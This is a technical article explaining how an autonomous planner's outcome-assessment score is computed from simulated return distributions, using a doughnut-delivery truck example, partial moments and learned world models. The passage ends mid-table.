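# Outcome assessment: scoring an autonomous planner's confidence from its predicted reward distribution

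## What an outcome assessment tells a user

Outcome assessment lets an autonomous robot's planning software report, before a task begins, how well the task is likely to turn out. The software simulates its plan many times, adds up the reward from each run, and reduces the totals to one number between -1 and 1. The number is high when the predicted margins above the user's minimum reward outweigh the predicted shortfalls below it, and low when the reverse is true.

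An outcome assessment helps a supervisor decide whether to send a robot out on a job or hold it back. The supervisor knows what result would be good enough but usually knows little about the planning algorithm and has no time to study it. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways software can inform a user's trust, treat this as ordinary delegation, in which the person handing over the job cares less about how the subordinate will do it than about whether the subordinate can. The supervisor can err through misuse, which in research on automation means relying on a machine too much, or through disuse, which means leaving a capable machine idle. They argue for judging any such assessment by what people then do, because what people say about their trust can mislead. They cite an experiment in which feedback on a system's performance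 raised the trust people reported without a corresponding change in their behaviour.

*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarises a later test of that kind by Israelsen. In the test, 255 paid online participants supervised a simulated delivery truck and chose only whether to dispatch it on each of 40 possible runs. Showing participants an outcome assessment, a related score for the quality of the planning algorithm, or both had a strong positive effect on the total points they earned. The effect on self-reported trust was weaker, and decision time hardly changed.

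### The delivery-truck problem

The truck comes from a small example that the measure's developers have used for years. In the version in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), an autonomous truck carries doughnuts across a road network to a delivery point. A motorcycle gang roams the same roads and will steal the load if it intercepts the truck. Roadside sensors give evidence of where the gang is. At each step the truck can go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. It can take a slow route that lets it locate the gang first, or a quicker one that leaves it uncertain where the gang is. A human dispatcher, who has no detailed knowledge of the software or control over it, can approve or cancel the run before it starts.

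Three rewards tell the planner what matters:

- -100 for each time step in which the truck has not yet reached the goal and is not in the same place as the gang
- -1000 if the gang catches it
- +1000 if it reaches the goal uncaught

The developers picked these values arbitrarily, to express a preference for arriving, arriving soon and arriving with the doughnuts. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) used an older version of the problem, in which a ground vehicle escorts a VIP past a hostile pursuer. It has the same rewards for escape and capture, but the penalty for each step is only 1.

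### From rewards to a return distribution

Planners of this type treat the task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting step by step under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, a transition model and a reward function. The states are the situations that can arise. For the truck, a state is the pair of positions of truck and gang, so a network of 13 junctions (one of the sizes in the 2018 paper) gives 13 × 13 = 169 states. The actions are the moves available in each state. The transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. In the 2018 experiments, the vehicle moved to the cell it steered towards with a set probability and otherwise ended up in a different neighbouring cell. The reward function assigns a number to each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present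 state and action.

This description fits the truck problem exactly only if the sensors give the planner the gang's position at every step. When the position is uncertain, the planner has to use probabilities over positions, and the task becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. Israelsen and colleagues mostly keep to the simpler, fully observable case.

A policy is a rule that names an action for every state. The algorithm that searches for a good policy is the solver, and what it usually tries to maximise is the value of a state s, the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on:

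V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces each reward more the later it arrives. With γ = 0.95, a reward of +1000 ten steps away counts as about +600. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks with no fixed end and makes the planner favor earlier rewards.

Outcome assessment normally doesn't discount rewards, so the return, Z, is the sum of the rewards over one complete run. If the truck arrives after n penalised steps, Z = 1000 - 100n. If the gang catches it after n penalised steps, the run ends and Z = -1000 - 100n. The user's threshold, z*, is the lowest return the user would accept. To meet a threshold of 0, the truck must arrive uncaught after at most ten penalised steps.

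The same policy on the same roads will earn different returns on different runs because the gang does not always move the same way. The return distribution gives the probability of each possible return under a fixed policy. The planner estimates this distribution by running the task repeatedly in a simulator, called the world model. Each simulated run is called a rollout.

A toy distribution makes the later arithmetic easy to follow:

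- Z = +500 with probability 0.9
- Z = -1500 with probability 0.1
- threshold z* = 0

These figures are invented for illustration, but they agree with the truck's rewards. An arrival after five penalised steps returns +500, and a capture after five returns -1500. The truck's simulated returns also fall into two groups, arrivals and captures, but vary more within each group.

### Why the planner's expected value is not enough

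The planner already rates its plan by expected return, so a second number needs some justification. Without discounting, the toy distribution has an expected return of 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × (-1500) = 300, but no single run earns 300. Two other hypothetical plans have the same expected return.

| Plan | Possible returns | Expected return | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long detour, never caught | +300 always | 300 | 0% |
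| Toy distribution | +500 (90%), -1500 (10%) | 300 | 10% |
| Short exposed route | +900 (70%), -1100 (30%) | 300 | 30% |

A planner that maximises expected return has no reason to prefer any of the three, but a dispatcher very likely does, especially if the truck is carrying medical supplies. Expected return doesn't show how widely returns vary (the standard deviations are 0, 600 and about 917), or their skew, the lopsidedness that comes from many modest successes and a few bad failures. It also doesn't show the worst case, which can be worse for a plan that fails less often. The toy plan fails a third as often as the exposed route, but its failures have lower returns because the truck spends more steps on the road before the gang takes the load. Israelsen and colleagues make the general point that a value function combines favourable and unfavourable outcomes into a single average, from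 which they can't be separated.

The expected return also has no familiar unit, so a dispatcher who reads "300" has nothing to compare it with. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy the same but raises the expected return to 3000. The journal article extends this to affine changes, which multiply rewards by a positive constant and add a shift. That holds where the shift adds the same amount to every policy's return, but the truck's runs end at different times. Adding 100 to the reward of every step would cancel the cost of loitering and could well change the route. In the older VIP version, each step costs 1, so the toy plan's five-step journeys return either +995 or -1005. The expected return rises from 300 to 795, although the vehicle drives the same roads and gets caught just as often.

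A user could set a minimum value for every state and check the planner's value function against these minimums. Israelsen and colleagues reject this as onerous because even the 13-junction network would need 169 minimums, some for situations the truck will almost never meet. They also observe that designers adjust rewards until the robot's behaviour looks right, so the rewards reflect those adjustments as much as what anyone wants.

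The approach keeps two functions separate. The planner uses its own utility to find a policy, so a computer must be able to optimise that utility. The second function, called a meta-utility, is applied once the policy exists and expresses how the user feels about results above and below a threshold, z*. The outcome assessment score, I_O, is built on a meta-utility and compares the expected margin above z* with the expected margin below it. The user has to supply only z*.

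### Where the measure comes from, and what it takes for granted

The idea that a machine should report confidence in itself is older than the outcome assessment formula. In 2015, Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes proposed a "trust annunciator panel", a display showing how uncertainty in a vehicle's sensors and planning algorithm would affect the quality of its output and the mission. Human experts supplied the ratings. This is a reasonable way to capture an experienced engineer's knowledge, but someone has to assign ratings in advance for every situation the vehicle might meet.

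Matthew Aitken's 2016 thesis, and a workshop paper of the same year with Ahmed and others, replaced the hand-made ratings with quantities that the planner can calculate from its own model and plan. Aitken divided self-confidence into five factors and found a way to compute one of them, outcome assessment. The 2018 paper added a method for a second factor, solver quality, and *Machine Self-confidence in Autonomous Systems via Meta-analysis of Decision Processes* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) presented the work in a conference volume. The fullest account is *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, whose journal version is dated August 2025. The framework is now called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, or FaMSeC. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022) describes the framework's assessments as relative to a user's expectations. The outcome assessment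 score depends directly on the user's threshold, so two dispatchers with different thresholds can get different scores for the same truck on the same roads.

Outcome assessment is one of five factors. The other four are alignment with the user's intent (did the system turn the request into the right task and rewards?), model and data validity (does the world model resemble the world?), solver quality (is the policy good enough for this task?) and past experience (how did similar tasks go?). These four mostly concern the parts of the system that produce the plan and the prediction, while outcome assessment concerns what the robot will achieve.

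The factors are meant to respond to different changes. If the dispatcher adds a compulsory stop on the way to the goal, outcome assessment should fall as the stop gets further from the goal, or as the acceptable time gets shorter, even if the software is as good as before. Giving a sampling-based solver more samples should raise solver quality, and a finer-grained model of the roads should raise model validity. In practice, the factors interact. A finer model is harder to solve, so solver quality may drop unless the solver gets more computing time, and a poorer policy will change the outcomes.

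Aitken's method avoided these interactions by holding the other four factors at their ideal values. Israelsen and colleagues state in their 2018 paper that it assumed a perfectly known model, a correctly interpreted command and reward function, an optimal policy, and a task the system had encountered before. Under these assumptions, a low score can only mean that the task is hard by the user's standard, because no other policy would have a higher expected value. The 2018 paper therefore treats the score as a measure of intrinsic task difficulty.

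With a real robot, each of those assumptions can fail. Bad weather may degrade the roadside sensors in a way the designers never modelled, and running more rollouts won't help because each one repeats the same error. A dispatcher may care about fuel or potholes, which the rewards leave out, so a high score doesn't account for either. A rough solver may return a poor policy, so a low score could result from a poor plan even if the roads are passable. The 2018 paper illustrates solver quality with an analogy to athletes. A very able athlete who is far behind in a game can know that winning is nearly impossible, which corresponds to high solver quality and a low outcome assessment. A weak and naive athlete may misjudge the game altogether, in which case the outcome assessment can't be trusted, whether it is high or low.

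## Producing the predicted return distribution

A planner usually gets its return distribution by brute force, simulating the task many times and keeping the totals. For the delivery truck, the procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the start state, meaning the present positions of the truck and the gang.
2. Fix the policy, or the planning method that will choose the actions.
3. Simulate one run. At each step, take the chosen action, draw the next state at random from the world model's probabilities and note the reward. Stop when the truck arrives, when the gang catches it or when time runs out.
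4. Add up the rewards and record the total as one return, Z.
5. Go back to the same start state and repeat with fresh random draws until there are N returns.

The N recorded returns form an empirical distribution in which each return has a weight of 1/N. The estimated probability of a return of z or less is the fraction of recorded returns at or below z. A histogram helps a person see the distribution's shape, but the score can be computed from the raw list of returns without choosing a bin width.

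Israelsen and colleagues used 10,000 rollouts for their example histogram of the truck's returns and 1,000 for each road network they compared. In the 10,000 rollouts, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck arrived, so the score at a threshold of 0 was negative.

If the true chance of capture is p, the standard error of its estimate from N rollouts is √(p(1 - p)/N). With p = 0.1, that is about one percentage point for 1,000 rollouts and 0.3 points for 10,000. Much rarer failures need many more rollouts to estimate with the same relative precision.

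### Discounting and the time limit

The truck's policy comes from value iteration, which recalculates the value of every state until the values settle. That calculation discounts later rewards, but the score uses undiscounted returns, mainly because they make the threshold easier to understand. Without discounting, a threshold of 0 allows ten penalised steps before arrival. With γ = 0.95, an arrival after n penalised steps has a discounted return of 1000γⁿ - 100(1 - γⁿ)/(1 - γ), which is about +95 for seven steps and -10 for eight. The same threshold would then allow only seven steps, a limit that few dispatchers could work out.

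Because of this mismatch, the planner gives a capture 20 steps away only 36% of the weight it has in the score, so it may accept late risks that the score penalises heavily. Another policy might then have a higher undiscounted return, and a low score could be due partly to the discounting rather than the difficulty of the roads.

Undiscounted returns also need runs that end. The 2018 paper by Israelsen and colleagues defines the return as a sum over infinitely many steps, but a truck that circled forever without arriving or getting caught would lose 100 points per step without limit. In practice the simulation stops after a maximum number of steps, the horizon, which can greatly affect the score. Suppose 1% of rollouts are still circling at the horizon. If the horizon is 50 steps, each returns -5000 and together they add 50 to the expected shortfall below 0. If it is 200 steps, they add 200,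 more than the 150 that all the captures add in the toy distribution. The horizon should therefore be based on the task, such as the battery life or delivery deadline, and not on what is convenient to compute.

### Planners that replan at every step

Value iteration produces a table with an action for every state, so each step of a rollout only needs a lookup. Many robots have no such table and instead plan a short way ahead, take one action, observe the result and plan again. A simulation that forecasts what such a robot will do has to include the replanning, because a robot that sticks to its first plan can't recover from an unlucky outcome.

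*Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) describes the procedure for a planner that replans at every step of each rollout. The planner proposes M action sequences, each h steps long. It uses a planning model to predict where each sequence would lead, scores the predictions with the reward function, and returns the first action of the best sequence. The world model then samples the next state, and the planner repeats the process from there.

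In the tests, the planning model was deterministic, while the world model that drew the next state was probabilistic. This is sensible if the real robot plans the same way, since the forecast should include any mistakes its planner will make. But planning at every step of every rollout takes a lot of computation. With 100 rollouts of 120 steps, 200 candidate sequences and a 20-step lookahead (invented but modest figures), the world model makes 12,000 predictions and the planning model makes 48 million.

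### Learned world models

The truck's designers wrote its simulator by hand. For a robot arm knocking a ball across a table, nobody can write down the transition probabilities, so the world model has to learn them from recorded runs. Acharya and colleagues used a recurrent variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE is a neural network that turns random numbers into realistic examples. In training, an encoder compresses each example into a few numbers, called the latent variable, and a decoder reconstructs the example from them. A penalty keeps the latent variable close to a simple, fixed distribution. After training, the decoder alone can generate new examples from random draws from that distribution. "Recurrent" means that the network also carries a memory from one time step to the next.

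The network learns the joint probability of all future states, given the first state and the actions:

p(s₁, …, s_T | s₀; a₀, …, a_{T-1}) = p(s₁ | s₀; a₀) × p(s₂ | s₀, s₁; a₀, a₁) × …

Each factor depends on the whole history, which the memory summarises. Acharya and colleagues trained the network on runs with random actions so that it could forecast for any policy or task. A forecast starts from a single real observation, s₀. The network predicts every later state and takes each prediction as input for the next step, so an early error can affect everything after it.

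They compared the VAE with two simpler models. One was a deterministic recurrent network, which has memory but predicts only one future. The other was a memoryless network that predicts a mean and variance for the next state and samples from the corresponding Gaussian, or bell curve. In CartPole, a cart must keep a pole upright for a whole run. In Pusher, a two-jointed arm must push a ball to a target. Some versions added random noise to the actions, and one version of Pusher varied the arm's strength without giving the model this information.

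The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of success and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always gives 50% scores 0.25. Each test used 1,000 forecasts.

| Test | Recurrent VAE | Memoryless Gaussian | Deterministic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, noisy actions | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
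| CartPole, average | 0.145 | 0.218 | 0.312 |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noisy actions | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |
| Pusher, average | 0.088 | 0.199 | 0.162 |

The deterministic network can only predict success or failure with certainty, so its Brier score is the share of predictions it got wrong. In noisy CartPole that was 48.5%, about the same as guessing by coin toss. In the Pusher tests, the Gaussian model came closest to the VAE when the actions were noisy, because the added noise was Gaussian. It did much worse when the arm's strength was hidden. A weak arm biases successive pushes in the same direction, but a memoryless model samples each step's error independently, so the errors tend to cancel out.

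Acharya and colleagues could also use the same rollouts to forecast when the ball would arrive and how fast it would travel. For one start state, 100 rollouts gave an 83% chance of reaching the target within 15 seconds and a 4% chance of exceeding 0.8 metres per second. But the Brier scores test only predictions of how often the robot succeeds. The outcome assessment score also depends on how far each return lies from the threshold, and a model that predicts the success rate correctly can still get those distances wrong.

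Later work has mostly improved forecasts over long horizons. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reproduced a neural simulator called the Robotic World Model and compared two ways of training it. One version learned to predict a single step from real data, and the other learned to continue from its own predictions, as the simulator must in a rollout. After 368 steps, the single-step version's error was 5.9 times as large as the other's. On one pair of held-out runs, its normalised error was 3.8, compared with 0.54 for the other version and 0.94 for simply predicting the training average. The single-step version was more accurate at one step, so accuracy on the next step is a poor guide to the accuracy of a whole return.

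Newer world models also generate video, which lets them test robot policies that act on camera images. *ProWorld* (2026) compares predicted and real success rates for 12 combinations of policy and task and finds a correlation of 0.95, against 0.33 and 0.67 for two other models. A high correlation means that better policies get higher forecasts, but the forecasts can still be too high. ProWorld's fitted line predicts about 19% success for a policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time. Without failed runs in the training data, the prediction would be 26%.

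One cause of such optimism, identified in *DreamTrue* (2026), is that the baseline models often generate video of the task being completed even after a failed grasp. The paper's training method cut the average error in success rates, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), by contrast, pretrained world models underestimated success on tasks lasting up to 40 seconds, and further training raised the correlation with real results to 0.87.

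*PlayWorld* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.88, across 18 policies. Each policy had only 20 real runs, so the measured success rate of a policy with a true rate of 80% would have a standard error of 9 points. These comparisons, like the earlier Brier scores, mainly concern success rates and provide little evidence about the margins.

### Chance in the world and ignorance in the model

Rollouts can differ because of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, such as which way the gang turns at a junction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, such as how fast traffic moves over a bridge that appears in few recorded runs. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. The 2022 VAE captured only the aleatoric part.

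A common way to estimate the epistemic part is to train an ensemble of several models from different random starting points. The scarcer the data, the more their predictions should differ. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, did this with VAEs and measured uncertainty as entropy, the spread of a distribution in bits. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual models' forecasts, and the epistemic part is the entropy of the pooled forecast minus that average.

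| Pusher condition | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) | Forecast success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.129 | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Noisy actions | 0.286 | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| Outside the training data | 0.153 | 0.690 | 84.3% |

The arm's forecasts were most uncertain outside its training data, but its forecast chance of success was higher there (84.3%) than with noisy actions (75.2%). Uncertainty about the ball's path lowers the forecast chance of success only when some of the possible paths miss the target. A user who saw only the two percentages could not tell that the higher one came from unfamiliar conditions.

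Pooling an ensemble's rollouts gives every model an equal share of the returns, so the variance of the pool is the average variance within the models plus the variance of their means. Suppose five models forecast a truck journey with no gang on the roads and no element of chance. Four predict arrival after five penalised steps, for a return of +500. The fifth predicts a slow bridge and arrival after 14 steps, for a return of -400. The pooled distribution has two peaks, with 80% of returns at +500 and 20% at -400. Because each model predicts a single return, the pool's standard deviation of 360 comes entirely from disagreement between the models.

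If all five models are equally credible, an 80% chance of a positive return is a fair summary for one dispatch but misleading for a hundred. The bridge is either slow or not, so either all hundred journeys will return +500 or all will return -400.

Pooling can also hide disagreement between models. If one model predicts a 2% chance of capture and another predicts 18%, the pooled chance is 10%, and the result can look exactly like the toy distribution from a single model that predicts 10% with little uncertainty. Scoring each model's rollouts separately, alongside the pool, would reveal the disagreement.

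Each rollout should also use the same model from start to finish. If two models err by 10 points of reward per step in opposite directions, their returns after 100 steps are 1000 above and 1000 below the truth. Picking one at random at every step makes most of those errors cancel, so the returns have a standard deviation of only 100. Averaging the models' predictions at each step is worse still, because it removes the disagreement between them.

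Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, identified double counting as a further problem. A VAE trained on little data can represent its own errors as noise in the world, and an ensemble then counts the same uncertainty a second time. To avoid this, they first trained the ensemble as ordinary recurrent networks, then trained a VAE only on the differences between the observed runs and the forecast of a randomly chosen ensemble member.

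In 250 Pusher scenarios, the new model had a Brier score of 0.072, against 0.391 for the earlier type of VAE and 0.416 for the memoryless Gaussian model. With a tenth of the training data, the scores were 0.061, 0.439 and 0.539. For a simulated drone carrying a payload of unknown mass, the new model scored 0.190 and the earlier VAE 0.272. With less data, they scored 0.245 and 0.327. The earlier VAE had scored 0.119 on noisy Pusher in 2022, but its 0.391 on this different Pusher task is worse than always forecasting 50%. A world model's accuracy on one task may therefore not carry over to another.

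Ensembles also have trouble over long horizons. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses 100 models because a typical ensemble of five represents uncertainty poorly once errors compound. Adding models may not help if they all err in the same direction. *Biased Dreams* (2026) finds this kind of failure in world models that predict in a compressed latent space. Over long rollouts, disagreement between the ensemble members stopped tracking the accumulated error, and the models overestimated the reward.

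*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Infoprop, a method that stops a rollout when the model becomes too uncertain. This suits training, where partial runs are still useful. But in an outcome assessment, a stopped rollout has no complete return, and leaving it out would bias the distribution towards familiar situations. It would be better to show the user what share of the rollouts stopped early.

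### Learning the return distribution directly

Distributional reinforcement learning does without rollouts at prediction time. A network learns from experience to map each state and action to a whole distribution of returns. It relies on the distributional Bellman equation, which for a fixed policy is

Z(s, a) = R + γZ(S′, A′), in distribution.

The return from the current state has the same distribution as the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state. To update its estimate, the algorithm scales the estimated return distributions of the possible next states by γ, shifts them by the reward and mixes them according to the probability of reaching each state.

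A computer can't store an arbitrary distribution, so it stores a finite summary. Categorical methods store probabilities on a fixed grid of returns. Quantile methods store a fixed number of equally likely returns and learn where to put them. A summary can be updated exactly if its value for one state depends only on the reward and the same summary for the next states. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019) proves that, among finite sets of statistics that are expectations of some function of the return Z, only the moments (the averages of Z, Z², Z³ and so on, up to some power) can be updated exactly. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) gives a corrected proof that quantiles can't be, even when other statistics are added.

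The outcome assessment score needs two other statistics. The upper partial moment (UPM) is the expected margin above the threshold, counting shortfalls as zero, and the lower partial moment (LPM) is the expected shortfall, counting excesses as zero. Neither survives the update at a fixed threshold, because the threshold moves. After a reward r, with Z′ as the return from the next state,

E[max(r + γZ′ - z*, 0)] = γ E[max(Z′ - (z* - r)/γ, 0)].

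The algorithm computes the UPM at z* for the current state from the UPM at (z* - r)/γ for the next state. In the undiscounted truck problem, every penalised step raises the threshold for the rest of the journey by 100. If the total reward must be at least 0 and the truck has already lost 300, the rest of the journey must earn at least 300.

Storing the ordinary moments instead doesn't solve the problem. The toy distribution has a mean of 300, a standard deviation of 600 and an LPM of 150 at a threshold of 0. A plan that returns +600 with probability 0.8 and -900 with probability 0.2 has the same mean and standard deviation, but its LPM is 180.

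The exact solution is to keep track of the reward so far. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add this running total, which they call the stock, to the state. They use it to find policies that pursue a target return, which is harder than evaluating a fixed policy. Without discounting, the stock c starts at -z* and each reward is added to it. The UPM is max(c, 0) at the end of a run, and at every earlier step it is the expected UPM of the next state and stock. The LPM is computed the same way from max(-c, 0). For the truck, the stock before the journey ends depends only on the number of steps taken, so a 50-step horizon needs at most 169 × 51 = 8,619 combinations of state and stock. A planner with a model this small could compute both margins exactly.

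A standard learned distribution gives only approximate margins. In a categorical method, an updated return usually falls between two grid points, and the algorithm splits its probability between them in a way that preserves the mean. Rowland and colleagues show that this makes the distribution too wide. Because UPM minus LPM always equals the mean minus z*, widening the distribution without changing its mean increases UPM and LPM by the same amount. Their ratio moves towards 1 and the score towards 0, so good plans look worse and bad plans look better. The undiscounted truck example avoids this error because all its rewards are multiples of 100, so a wide enough grid with that spacing represents every return exactly.

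For discounted tasks with a grid of K points across the full range of possible returns, Rowland and colleagues bound the average error of the stored statistics by γ/(2(1 - γ)(K - 1)). With 51 points, the bound is 0.19 for γ = 0.95 and 0.99 for γ = 0.99. The statistics lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 0.99 guarantees almost nothing. The bound is infinite for the undiscounted returns that the score uses.

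A more useful guarantee comes from the Wasserstein distance, the average gap between matching quantiles of two distributions. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) uses the fact that this distance limits the error in the average of any function that never changes faster than its input. The UPM and LPM are averages of such functions, so if the predicted distribution is within 20 points of the true one, each is off by at most 20 points. This limit doesn't apply to the probability of meeting the threshold. If the user's threshold is +500 and the model predicts +499 for the toy plan's successful runs, the UPM and LPM change by less than one point, but the predicted chance of meeting the threshold falls from 90% to zero.

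It is doubtful that trained networks get that close. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) tests three standard methods on small Atari-like games by restarting each game many times from a saved state and comparing the actual returns with the learned distribution. Across 33 training runs, the comparison refuted 40-95% of the strongest trade-offs between risk and reward that the networks had predicted. Ensembles and recalibration did not fix the problem. Checking the average is not enough either, because in one case in *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026), the learned distribution collapsed while its mean stayed roughly right. A planner with a simulator can compare its predicted distribution with actual returns by running some rollouts from the states where the decision matters.

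Learned return distributions normally represent only chance in the world. In *Weight a moment*, Zaghw, Dayan and Antonov (2026) also represent the learner's ignorance by keeping a probability distribution over the moments of the return, which narrows as experience accumulates. The moments they chose fit the update rule, but a finite set of moments does not determine the UPM and LPM.

Some robots already have a network that could supply a return distribution. *π∗0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) describes a robot that makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles boxes. Its value network predicts probabilities for 201 bins of undiscounted return. The rewards resemble the truck's, with -1 for each step, 0 at the end of a successful run and a large penalty for failure. The network trains on the totals of complete runs, without Bellman updates, so it avoids the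 grid error described above, apart from the rounding into bins. The robot's training uses only the mean of the prediction, but a few lines of code could add up the bins' probabilities on either side of a user's threshold.

The resulting score would need careful interpretation because the training runs include human demonstrations, corrections by human operators and attempts by older policies, so the predicted distribution reflects their behaviour as well as the current policy's. The designers also chose the failure penalty to keep the returns of failed runs well below those of successful ones, and its size would largely determine the LPM.

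In *OVOGO* (2026), a robot's value network predicts the distribution of values across previously recorded actions in a given state, which is not a return distribution. A wide distribution means some of those actions were much better than others, but the result of any one of them could still be nearly certain.

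## Computing the score from partial moments

Once the planner has its list of returns, the score takes only a few lines of arithmetic. It starts from the upper and lower partial moments, which in their general form are

UPM_α(z*) = E[ max(Z - z*, 0)^α ]

LPM_α(z*) = E[ max(z* - Z, 0)^α ]

The order, α, is the power to which each margin is raised before averaging. Order 0 counts runs, order 1 averages their margins, and order 2 averages the squares of the margins. UPM and LPM written without a subscript have order 1. *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints* (2020), which uses partial moments to train cautious software, credits the definition to Fishburn.

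The UPM and LPM are both averages over all the rollouts. In the toy distribution, a successful run has probability 0.9 and exceeds the threshold of 0 by 500, so the UPM is 0.9 × 500 = 450. A capture has probability 0.1 and falls short by 1500, so the LPM is 0.1 × 1500 = 150. Averaging over only the successes or only the failures would give 500 and 1500, which ignore how likely each outcome is.

A return equal to the threshold adds nothing to either moment at order 1. At order 0 it should count as a success, as when the truck arrives after exactly ten penalised steps. Israelsen and colleagues define the moments for continuous outcomes, where ties have zero probability. Their general formula has separate thresholds for gains and losses, and returns between the two count towards neither. For simplicity, they set both thresholds to z*.

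### From a ratio to a scale

The ratio UPM/LPM is 1 when the two moments balance. It is an awkward number to show a dispatcher, because all the bad plans lie between 0 and 1 and the good ones between 1 and infinity. Israelsen and colleagues therefore take its logarithm, which puts ratios of 3 and 1/3 at equal distances from zero, and pass the result through a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at both ends:

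I_O = 2 / (1 + e^(-k log(UPM/LPM))) - 1

The constant k, which must be positive, sets how steep the curve is around the balance point. The exponential and the logarithm cancel, since e^(-k log R) = R^(-k) for any ratio R. Putting everything over one denominator and multiplying top and bottom by UPM^k gives

I_O = (UPM^k - LPM^k) / (UPM^k + LPM^k)

and with k = 1 this becomes

I_O = (UPM - LPM) / (UPM + LPM).

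For the toy distribution, the fraction is (450 - 150)/(450 + 150) = 0.5. The fraction is also safer to program than the ratio. If no run falls below the threshold, the LPM is zero and the ratio is infinite, but the fraction is 1. It is undefined (0/0) only when every return equals the threshold.

The ratio of UPM to LPM is (1 + I_O)/(1 - I_O), where I_O is the score. The UPM is three times the LPM at a score of 0.5, nine times at 0.8, 19 times at 0.9 and 99 times at 0.98, so small differences in score near the top of the scale correspond to large differences in the ratio.

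Changing k changes how confident a plan looks, but never the sign of its score or the order of two plans. The toy plan scores 0.27 with k = 0.5, 0.5 with k = 1 and 0.8 with k = 2, so two systems with different values of k would report different numbers for identical predictions. Israelsen and colleagues plot the curve for k = 1, which is a good value to keep because it gives the score a simple meaning in terms of the average return.

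### The mean identity

For any number x, the positive part max(x, 0) equals (|x| + x)/2, and the negative part max(-x, 0) equals (|x| - x)/2. The actor-critic paper uses the same step in a proof about the LPM. Setting x = Z - z* and averaging gives two results:

UPM - LPM = E[Z] - z*

UPM + LPM = E|Z - z*|

Perelló, in *Downside Risk analysis applied to the Hedge Funds universe*, states the first of these for investment returns. Dividing it by the second gives

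I_O = (E[Z] - z*) / E|Z - z*|.

The score is the mean return minus the threshold, divided by the average distance between the individual returns and the threshold. With a list of rollouts, the software can add up the signed margins and divide by the sum of their absolute values. Ten runs that match the toy distribution exactly give (9 × 500 - 1500)/(9 × 500 + 1500) = 3000/6000 = 0.5.

The denominator can't be negative, so the sign of the score depends only on whether the mean return is above the threshold. The sign doesn't show whether a net gain is more likely than a net loss, although Israelsen and colleagues write that a mid-range positive score makes net gains "more likely" on an average run, and a negative one net losses. For example, if the truck always takes five penalised steps and arrives 70% of the time, its returns are +500 with probability 0.7 and -1500 with probability 0.3. Its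 mean return is then -100 and its score is -0.125, even though a net gain is more than twice as likely as a net loss. With these returns, the truck would have to arrive more than 75% of the time to get a positive score.

Israelsen and colleagues also recommend partial moments because they reflect the whole shape of the distribution. At order 1 with a single threshold, they do so only in a limited sense. Every return enters the calculation, but any two distributions with the same mean and the same average distance from z* get the same score.

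By the same identity, the score is a success rate, rescaled to run from -1 to 1, in which each run counts in proportion to its distance from the threshold. The distances of the ten toy runs add up to 6000 points, and the nine successes contribute 4500 of those, or 75%. Rescaling gives 2 × 0.75 - 1 = 0.5. If every run counted equally, the success rate would be 90% and the score 0.8.

So a score of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of success. Nor does it mean 75%, which is what someone would get by converting the scale back to a percentage. The toy truck succeeds nine times out of ten. The exact relationship is

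UPM/LPM = success odds × (average margin of successes / average shortfall of failures),

where the success odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. For the toy plan this is 9 × 500/1500 = 3. The score matches the success rate only when successes and failures lie, on average, equally far from the threshold. Israelsen and colleagues themselves warn that machine self-confidence is generally not the likelihood of success. A robot might be very likely to succeed but only just, and an engineer who wants a safety margin would not find that reassuring.

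### Choosing the order

If every success has the same margin and every failure the same shortfall, the general ratio is the success odds times (margin/shortfall)^α. In the toy distribution, the margin is a third of the shortfall, so each increase of 1 in the order divides the ratio by three. The ratio is 9, 3 and 1 at orders 0, 1 and 2, which gives scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0. At order 3, the score would be -0.5. The order, which the user never sees, can therefore determine whether the same distribution looks excellent, fair or poor.

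The three plans introduced earlier, which all have an expected return of 300, show how much depends on this choice.

| Plan | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
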